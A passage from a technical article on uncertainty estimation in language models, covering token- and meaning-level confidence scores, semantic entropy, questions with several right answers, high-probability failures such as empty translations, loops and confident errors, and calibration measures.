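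Replacing the softmax solves only half of the problem, because each training example still shows one continuation. If training counted "start" as wrong whenever the example said "begin", and the reverse, each verb would be right half the time and the best score for both would again be 0.5. The choice of wrong examples therefore matters a great deal. At each step, training raises the score of the token $y^*$ in the data and lowers the scores of a set $N$ of ten other tokens:

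$$\text{loss} = -\log s(y^*) - \sum_{v \in N} \log\bigl(1 - s(v)\bigr)$$

Random tokens make poor wrong examples because most are so obviously wrong that the layer learns little from them. Common words also appear often as right examples and seldom as wrong ones, so the layer gives them high scores everywhere. Drawing tokens according to their frequency in the data corrects this imbalance. Drawing them from the model's own distribution gives more plausible wrong examples, but many of these are good alternatives. Dinh and Niehues therefore use the BoostedProb rule to find the dominant tokens and exclude them from the wrong examples.

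The table shows how strongly two translation models' scores for their own English–German output correlate with quality. COMET-Kiwi is a separate estimator trained on human ratings.

| Method | Small Transformer | DeltaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| BoostedProb | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Sigmoid Head, random wrong examples | 0.163 | 0.209 |
| Sigmoid Head, wrong examples by frequency | 0.521 | 0.209 |
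| Sigmoid Head, by frequency without dominant tokens | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.722 | 0.634 |

With random wrong examples, the new layer was no better than the softmax for the small model. Excluding dominant tokens made by far the largest difference for DeltaLM. COMET-Kiwi's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because XCOMET, the quality measure here, is from the same family.

When the models scored translations by other systems, their scores could be compared with human ratings. With Tower, a 7-billion-parameter model, the Sigmoid Head had an average correlation of 0.217 with these ratings on general texts from the WMT campaign, compared with 0.377 for COMET-Kiwi. On biomedical texts, the Sigmoid Head reached 0.325 and COMET-Kiwi 0.197. COMET-Kiwi was trained on WMT ratings, so the general texts were closer to its training data than the biomedical texts were. BoostedProb, which needs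 no training, reached 0.314 on the biomedical texts, only 0.011 below the Sigmoid Head.

On other tasks, Dinh and Niehues compared the scores with labels of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, using a loss in which lower is better. The Sigmoid Head had a much lower loss than the softmax, at 1.70 against 9.42 on general questions and 0.64 against 12.80 on school mathematics. But giving every answer a score of 0.5, which carries no information about which answers are right, would have a loss of 0.69, so the Sigmoid Head still did worse than that on general questions. Training the layer also requires access to the model's weights and suitable training data, and few developers publish the data their models learned from.

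### Claim-conditioned probability

Neither BoostedProb nor the Sigmoid Head checks what the alternatives mean. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues designed for factual claims, does. For each word in a claim, it takes the ten most probable alternatives and puts each one in the word's place. A small model trained on textual entailment then compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the method treats the two as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the method treats it as a different answer to the same question. If it does neither, the alternative belongs to another topic and drops out:

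$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradicting meaning})}$$

Suppose the model wrote "She graduated in maths", and "maths" had a probability of 0.125. Among the alternatives, "mathematics" (0.125) keeps the meaning, "physics" (0.25) contradicts it, and "1962" concerns something else, so the score leaves it out. The score is (0.125 + 0.125) / (0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25), or 0.5, which reflects an even choice between two subjects. Function words such as "of" get a score of 1, and the score of a claim is the product of its words' scores.

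On English biographies written by four models, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product of probabilities. On 100 claims that people had checked, it reached 0.78 and the plain product 0.67. FactScore, a tool that looks claims up in Wikipedia, reached 0.72 on the same claims, but 100 claims are too few for a firm ranking. In one biography of Madonna, claim-conditioned probability flagged a claim that gave the wrong number of awards, while the plain product flagged a correct claim.

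The entailment model added about 8% to the running time, or 3% in a smaller version. These figures exclude the time needed to split the text into claims and match them to words. Giving the entailment model the whole preceding sentence instead of just the claim lowered the AUROC by more than 0.07. Because the method replaces one word at a time, it can miss paraphrases that differ in structure, such as "She has a degree in maths".

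### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so differences in structure matter less. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting false answers in a 2024 article in *Nature*. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that entail each other in both directions. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

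$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x) \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives only four answers to the question about Scotland's capital.

| Answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 0.4 | Edinburgh |
| It is Edinburgh | 0.3 | Edinburgh |
| The capital is Edinburgh | 0.2 | Edinburgh |
| Glasgow | 0.1 | Glasgow |

The ordinary sequence entropy is 1.85 bits because it counts four different outcomes. Grouping the three phrasings gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 1.38 bits is uncertainty about wording.

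Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. If the entailment model failed to match "The capital is Edinburgh" with the other two phrasings, the entropy would be 1.16 bits. If it put Glasgow in the same group as Edinburgh, the entropy would be zero, hiding the model's uncertainty. Short answers are easy to group, but it is unclear whether two paragraphs belong together when they agree on most points and differ on one.

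Semantic entropy also requires a lot of computation, because the program has to generate ten answers and may then need 90 entailment checks to compare every pair in both directions. Like sequence entropy, it gives one score per question, so "Glasgow" gets the same 0.47 bits as "Edinburgh". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, tried to avoid using an entailment model. They generated 100 candidates with beam search and computed two confidence scores from how the probability was distributed among them. The first score divides the probability of the best candidate by that of the candidate at rank $k$. If $k$ is larger than the number of good outputs, this ratio is high when the good outputs are clearly more probable than the rest. The second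 score sums the squares of the normalised probabilities, which gives 1 for a single certain candidate, 0.5 for two equally probable ones and 0.01 for a hundred. This second score therefore still penalises a second good wording, though much less than a long list of poor ones.

On German–English translation with the model BART, the ratio had a correlation of 0.65 with quality, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability. With Flan-T5, the ratio did worse than the average token probability, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.37 respectively. The best $k$ also differed between tasks, so Flores and colleagues had to choose it using outputs of known quality.

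### Questions with several right answers

Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but some questions have right answers that differ in meaning. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) isolate this case with a dataset of 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several. The third leaves out information needed to answer it, so the only right response is to ask for clarification.

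The table gives the PRR, averaged over five models. In the last column, questions with one right answer are mixed with unclear ones.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

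When several answers were right, the performance of semantic entropy fell as much as that of sequence probability. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ right answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a surprisal of $\log N$, and grouping synonyms does not change that. The unclear questions had the opposite effect, and the scores indicated too much confidence. The models almost never asked what the user meant and instead answered one interpretation, often with high probability.

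*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 12,000 questions with one to six right answers each. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62% as the number of right answers grew, because the questions became easier. Its confidence fell from 61% to 45% when measured by semantic entropy, and from 78% to 71% when measured by perplexity. Confidence fell more for larger models. A score based on agreement among samples dropped 15 points with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 6 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has probably learned more of the right answers, and so its samples vary more among them.

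Wang and colleagues' remedy resembles BoostedProb but works on whole answers. They sample several answers and add up their sequence probabilities. Two right answers with probability 0.45 each would total 0.90, while ten guesses with probability 0.03 each would total 0.30. On a mixture of questions with one to six right answers, this total had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement among samples, 0.738 for perplexity and 0.725 for semantic entropy. The gain is small, and the method shares a weakness with BoostedProb, since the total is also high when the model splits most of its probability between a right answer and a wrong one.

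The earlier *MAQA* (2024) was more favourable, finding that entropy and agreement among samples still estimated a model's uncertainty effectively when questions had several answers. The phrasing of the questions may explain the difference. Goloburda and colleagues started from the MAQA dataset and note that its questions usually require all the right answers, whereas theirs require one. A model able to identify both factions in the English Civil War can give the same complete list every time, but its answers will vary if it has to name only one.

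Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that a model's answer distribution alone is not enough to estimate its epistemic uncertainty when a question has several right answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers $p^*$ to the model's distribution $p$. When only one answer is right, this equals the surprisal of that answer, so a widely spread distribution must have a large error. With several right answers, a widely spread distribution may have little or no error. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is zero if both are right and equally likely under $p^*$, but 1 bit if only one is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can tell them apart. In their tests on ambiguous questions,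 existing methods performed close to random.

That last result is less alarming if you only want to know whether an answer is right. Tomov and colleagues include a question that asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, and they estimate the true distribution from how often texts mention each name, at 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that answers "Elsa" with probability 0.98 and "Anna" with 0.02 is always right, but its divergence from that distribution is 0.97 bits, nearly as large as for the model that is split between a right and a wrong answer. They test whether a score detects such mismatches, which is stricter than testing whether it detects errors. Goloburda and colleagues tested for errors, and the scores they examined became weaker but remained useful.

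If the distribution is not enough, information about the question might help. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and used the prediction to decide how to interpret the uncertainty score. One ambiguous question is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers. With Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, a dataset in which over half the questions are ambiguous, the PRR of semantic entropy rose from 0.421 to 0.513, and that of the highest sequence probability among the samples from 0.483 to 0.512.

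Staliūnaitė and colleagues take semantic entropy's lower starting score as a sign that grouping answers by meaning works less well when questions are ambiguous. But on TriviaQA, where only about 16% of questions are ambiguous, sequence probability had an even larger lead, at 0.738 against 0.641. Oddly, predicted ambiguity also helped semantic entropy more than the true labels, which raised its PRR only to 0.471. The prediction may be more informative because it is graded while the labels are yes or no, but it may also reflect something else that makes questions hard.

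## When a high probability goes with bad text

A good text can have a low probability because many other good texts share the total probability. A model can also give a high probability to bad text, such as an empty translation, an endlessly repeated sentence or a false answer, which is more dangerous for anyone who uses probability to decide which outputs to accept.

### The argument from training

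Each step in the usual argument for treating probability as a measure of quality is partly true but has exceptions. The argument is that most training text is competently written, so good continuations are more frequent in it than bad ones. Training moves a model's probabilities towards those frequencies, so a higher probability should indicate better text.

Models learn the faults in their training text. In some translation data, for example, the "translation" is just a copy of the source sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that an English–French system output such copies 2.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20, which finds more probable outputs. Once the system has copied a few words, the rest of the copy is highly probable. Models also learn common misconceptions from text that is well written but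 false.

Training also doesn't reproduce the frequencies exactly. Many translation systems used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for every token other than the right one. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), this mainly makes translations of normal length less probable, but also makes an empty one more probable.

Even a perfectly trained model can give a bad text a higher probability than any good one, because good continuations are more frequent as a group, while the score applies to a single text. Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes a good story of 100 tokens, choosing between two equally good and equally likely tokens at each step. On average, 999 of every 1,000 samples are good stories. But each of the $2^{100}$ possible stories has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$,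 so the empty text is by far the most probable output. A stock phrase has a similar advantage over a detailed answer because its probability is split among fewer possible wordings.

### Searching for the most probable output

Translation researchers ran into this problem when they improved their search methods. In the older statistical systems, a wider beam usually gave better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems almost always got worse beyond a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. Its BLEU score, a measure of word overlap, fell by more than 20 points. The outputs had less than a third of the words they should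 have had, and 37.3% of them were empty.

Beam search can miss the most probable translation even with a beam of 1,000. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. Adding a token can't raise the probability of a text, so the search discards any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-to-German model.

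| Decoding method | BLEU | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary decoding worked well only because it failed to find this empty output. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the most probable output was nearly always empty. This is expected, because an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the output gets longer. If a model gives an immediate stop a probability of 0.0001 and the tokens of a translation an average of 0.75 each, a ten-token translation has a probability of 0.056 and is much more probable than the empty output. A 40-token translation has a probability of only 0.00001, which makes it less probable than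 the empty output.

A larger and better model produced fewer empty outputs (25.8%). Ruling out very short translations did not solve the problem, because the search then returned many that were only a little longer than the minimum. Results were much better when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length instead. On about half the test set, exact search scored 37.0 when restricted to the length of the beam-search output, the same as beam search itself, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the reference. So among translations of the right length, the most probable one was usually good.

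Stahlberg and Byrne are more pessimistic about dividing the log-probability by length, concluding that it leaves the underlying fault in the model. The division restored normal lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of plain beam search. However, beam search with the same division scored 36.3, so the small loss seems to come from the division and not from finding more probable outputs. Murray and Chiang instead corrected the length with a tuned bonus for each word, and their beam of 1,000 then scored 0.8 points higher than the uncorrected beam of 10.

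The defect also depends on the task. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce a particular grammatical form of a word. The most probable output was almost never empty, and greedy decoding often found it. Outputs in this task are short and usually have one correct form, so probability is rarely split among many good alternatives.

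### Repetition

In open-ended writing, a search for probable text also leads to loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam width of 32, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and with 64 or more it stopped without writing anything.

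"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" (Holtzman et al., 2020) found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase is repeated, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly sampled ones. Human-written text had lower token probabilities than beam-search text, and its probabilities varied much more from word to word. Text sampled from the full distribution was less probable than human writing and often incoherent.

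In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition affects token probabilities by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. After one repeat, more than 90% of the token probabilities were higher than the first time. Sentences that started out more probable reached very high values sooner, which puts the output of greedy decoding and beam search at particular risk of repetition. Yet human writing rarely repeats a whole sentence back to back, with a rate of about 0.02% in the Wikipedia text used to train the model.

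The model's probabilities for repeated text are far from the frequencies in its training data, but the data may still cause the repetition. Names and set phrases recur throughout a document, so copying an earlier word is often a good prediction. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, report a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and loops in the output. When they made the model attend less to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. Perhaps models learn to copy words and phrases, and then copy whole sentences too.

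Most of the scores defined so far can be better for text stuck in a loop than for sensible text. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and then repeats them nine times with a probability of 0.99 per token. The 200 tokens have a total log-probability of −25.9 and a perplexity of 1.14. A sensible text of the same length with a probability of 0.5 per token has a log-probability of −138.6 and a perplexity of 2. Entropy is also close to zero inside the loop. The lowest token probability is less misleading because later repeats cannot raise it, and Gupta and colleagues found it useful for spotting repetitive translations. A program that looks for repeated phrases would detect loops more reliably than any of these scores.

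Better training has made loops less common, but the mechanism remains. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studied language models with some parameters removed to save computation. When the input repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", the probabilities of its tokens quickly approached their maximum.

### The probability-quality paradox

If both very probable and very improbable texts tend to be bad, the best texts should lie somewhere in between. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose where. They start with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so we should expect to see roughly 60 heads.

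They argue that readers likewise expect a text to carry a normal amount of information, measured by its total surprisal. Text with much less is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. The normal amount is the sequence entropy, the average surprisal of texts sampled from the model. If this is right, quality should fall as the following distance grows:

$$d(y) = \bigl|-\log P(y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x)\bigr|$$

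To test the idea, Meister and colleagues generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using greedy decoding, several kinds of beam search and several kinds of sampling. For each task, five people rated 200 examples from each decoding method on a scale from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy. They also rated the human-written references without being told which text was which. The researchers used 100 samples to estimate the entropy for each prompt or article.

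For stories, the human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts both had a surprisal close to the entropy. The worst-rated texts mostly had a much lower surprisal, so they were too probable. The pattern held after dividing by length, so the shortness of bad texts did not fully explain it. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than the rest. The summaries showed similar tendencies.

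The experiment gives stronger evidence that people dislike text that is too predictable than that they dislike text that is too surprising, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprisal above the range. Text with a normal surprisal can also be bad. Random samples from the model have a normal surprisal on average, but they are often incoherent. The idea also makes little sense for short factual answers. If a model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.95, the answer has less surprisal than the average sample, but being predictable doesn't make it a worse answer.

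### Single texts and averages

The models in those experiments had not been trained on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models that had. In this kind of training, a second model called a reward model gives each text a score $r(y)$ that imitates human ratings, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. If $p$ is the model before this training and $q$ the ideal result, then

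$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

where $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single text, $\log q(y)$ can take many values, so a text can have both a high original probability and a high reward. But the average of $\log q(y)$ over a large number of samples from $q$ is almost certain to be close to a constant, the negative of the entropy of $q$. The averages of the two terms on the right must then also add up to a constant. If one large collection of samples has a higher average log-probability under $p$ than another, it must have a lower average reward.

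An invented example shows how both relations can hold at once. Two collections contain two texts each, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Text | Log-probability before preference training | Reward | Log-probability + reward/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −40 | 1 | −30 |
| A2 | −20 | 3 | 10 |
| Average of A | −30 | 2 | −10 |
| B1 | −50 | 2 | −30 |
| B2 | −30 | 4 | 10 |
| Average of B | −40 | 3 | −10 |

Within each collection, the more probable text has the higher reward, and across all four texts the correlation between probability and reward is 0.6. But collection A, which has the higher average probability, has the lower average reward. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

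Tan and colleagues tested whether more probable text is worse, using a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful. They generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. For single texts, the rank correlation between original log-probability and reward was 0.38. They then drew large random collections from the texts for each combination, and the correlation between the collections' average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. There is probably less evidence for this second correlation than there seems to be. Each collection had 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 texts, so collections from one combination must have been almost identical, and the correlation mostly reflects differences between the 25 combinations.

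"Quality" here is a reward model's score, and the probability comes from the model before preference training. Most users would have only the finished model's probability. The positive correlation for single texts matters more for someone checking individual outputs. The reversal is a reason not to compare two sampling settings by the average probability of their outputs, since the setting with the higher average may produce worse texts.

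### False answers with high probability

Loops and empty outputs are easy to recognise without a score, but false answers are harder. A model can give a false answer a high probability because, for example, it has learned a common misconception, as described above, or because it lacks the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false statements are bound to arise where a model cannot distinguish them from facts, and that most tests then encourage guessing because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

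A model that lacks a fact need not be confident in its answer. If it has never seen an obscure person's year of birth, it could spread its probability over many years, giving high entropy. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that base models mostly behave this way and post-trained models do so less. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities (the reciprocal of perplexity) was at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

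| Model | Confident and wrong, base | Confident and wrong, post-trained | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 23% |

A user who accepted only answers scoring at least 0.95 would therefore have been wrong about one time in 30 with the base models, but up to one time in four with the post-trained ones. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

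Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their test only partly supports this. They gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the chat format. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But for the Llama model, removing the chat format cut them from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model, so the format accounted for most of the increase there. Part of the reason may be that chat formats encourage full sentences, whose predictable words raise the mean.

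A wrong opening can also lead to confident errors, because it can make further false details likely. For example, a biography that gets the profession wrong may go on to include a made-up award. The model's uncertainty then shows only at the first mistake. If that token had a probability of 0.10 and the 29 others had 0.98 each, the geometric mean for all 30 tokens would still be 0.91. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this effect, known as snowballing, in which models follow an initial error with further false explanations.

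### Confident errors by models that can answer correctly

Some confident errors occur even though the model can produce the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding them, which *HACK* extended. The method is to ask a question six times, keep it only if the model is right every time, and then ask it again with a different prompt, such as one written in the voice of a child. In one *HACK* example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

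In *HACK*, the new prompts led three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly. Of the errors under natural-sounding prompts, 9% to 43% were highly certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Highly certain errors were a much smaller share of all the questions. For the base version of Mistral 7B, with certainty measured by the probability of the answer's first token, they made up roughly 1% on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

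"Certain" here means above the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which can be as low as 0.5. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. These errors don't seem to be random, because the same questions tended to produce them under different prompts far more often than chance would predict. But six correct answers to one form of a question are a limited test of knowledge, and the models may have learned some of these facts only weakly.

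In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) took questions that models answered wrongly and added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right answer. In nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, the sum was at least 0.2 for 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, with higher shares for larger models. Sometimes a model gave a wrong answer because the right answer's probability was split between wordings. For a question about St Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, but greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", with 0.312.

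These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer available. In about 80% of the cases, it chose a first token that could begin the right answer but then continued wrongly, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers both names, so it is weak evidence that the right one was available. Cases with a wrong first token made up only 3% to 10% of all errors. The wrong token also often had a probability well below 1, averaging 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest.

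Few comparable measurements exist for the strongest commercial models, whose token probabilities are often unavailable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether such models could choose correctly between two items when they knew the relevant facts about both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose wrongly in 2.6% of cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 6.0% and GPT-5.2 in 6.3%. The study recorded the models' stated confidence, not their token probabilities, so it does not show how probable the wrong answers were.

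### Errors that the distribution cannot reveal

Scores based only on a model's token distributions cannot distinguish a correct answer from a false one if the model gives both the same probability and spreads the rest in the same way. They therefore cannot detect a misconception that the model has learned as firmly as a fact, or a guess that post-training has made as certain as knowledge. Nor can they detect a false detail that follows naturally from an earlier mistake, if they cover only that detail.

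Drawing more answers from the same model often doesn't help to detect confident errors, because the new answers come from the same distribution. When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of post-trained models ten times each, the models repeated the same false answer every time in 68.4% of cases. In their tests, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones. That is far worse than sampling methods have done in other tests of post-trained models, perhaps because the models had answered these questions with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models questions about financial reports and drew eight more answers to each. On one dataset, 5% to 19% of all answers were wrong even though the eight samples all agreed, and on another, 4% to 7% were.

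A model's internal activations may contain information that its output probabilities lack. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect errors. The classifiers caught more of the high-certainty errors than certainty-based methods did, but still missed many. Huang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities and found no early warning of confident errors, which developed in much the same way as confident correct answers. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can use patterns in the activations that have no effect on the predicted token. But training such a classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked as right or wrong.

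## Whether a probability can be read as a chance of being right

Confident errors do not by themselves make a score misleading. If a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.95, about five of them ought to be wrong. The score misleads if 25 are wrong. A confidence score $c$ is calibrated if, among all the answers with a score of $q$, the share of right answers is also $q$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid c = q) = q$$

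Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a score is calibrated. The usual method is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it.

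| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

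This gives an ECE of 0.14 for the table. The average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.71, a difference of 0.10, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets overconfidence in the others. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap so that such errors do not cancel.

Liang and colleagues pointed out that a score can have an ECE of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a model that is right 70% of the time, a constant score of 0.7 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21, while scoring every right answer 1 and every wrong one 0 would give a Brier score of zero.

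### Tokens, strings and meanings

A model's next-token probabilities can be calibrated without being the chance that its answer is right. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and has four possible outputs.

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.33 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.25 |
| Rome | 0.02 |

A model's next-token probabilities are calibrated on human-written text if, of all the tokens it gives a probability of 0.40, 40% are the ones the author used. Its string probabilities are calibrated if strings with a probability of 0.25 match the author's text word for word 25% of the time. For calibration of meaning, the three phrasings of "Paris" count as one answer with a probability of 0.98, and such answers should be right 98% of the time. All these probabilities can be accurate at once, but someone who read the 0.25 for "The capital of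 France is Paris" as the chance that the sentence is true would reject a correct answer.

Next-token calibration also averages over all kinds of tokens, few of which determine whether a statement is correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.7. Of these, 900 are ordinary words, and 648 of them match the text. The other 100 are names and dates, and 52 of them match. In total, 700 of the 1,000 tokens match, so the model is calibrated on the group as a whole, but its names and dates are right only 52% of the time.

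When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the token, the string and the answer are the same thing. Early research on calibration relied heavily on this format, and the best-known examples are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). Base models were well calibrated on such questions, and further training on human preferences often made their calibration worse. These models are now several generations old, and the results did not show whether the same would hold for answers in a model's own words.

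### How ordinary training could calibrate answers

Cross-entropy training favours calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by a simple change to its probabilities. Suppose that whenever a model gives a token a probability of 0.7, that token comes next only 60% of the time. If only one other token is possible, the average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3$, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest value possible here.

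*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to meanings. It uses a function that assigns every output to an answer, so that all phrasings of "Paris" count as the same answer. A model's semantic confidence is the total probability of all outputs that give its most likely answer. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that answer is right, so that, for example, the answer is right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%.

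Suppose a model is 70% confident in its favoured answers but only 60% of them are right. Its confidence drops to 60% if the probability of every phrasing of the favoured answer is multiplied by 6/7 and that of every other output by 4/3. The loss then rises by $\ln(7/6)$, or 0.154, when the favoured answer is right and falls by $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.288, when it is wrong. On average, the loss falls by 0.023, the same improvement as in the token example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

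The argument then assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible for base models, since developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care about accuracy, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

Whether the adjustment is easy depends on how early the model can foresee its answer. A model writes one token at a time, so it can only make "Paris" less likely by changing the probabilities of the tokens that lead there. Let $g(v)$ be the chance that the output will end up giving the favoured answer once the model has written token $v$. To change the weight of that answer by a factor $w$, the model has to change each next-token probability $p(v)$ to

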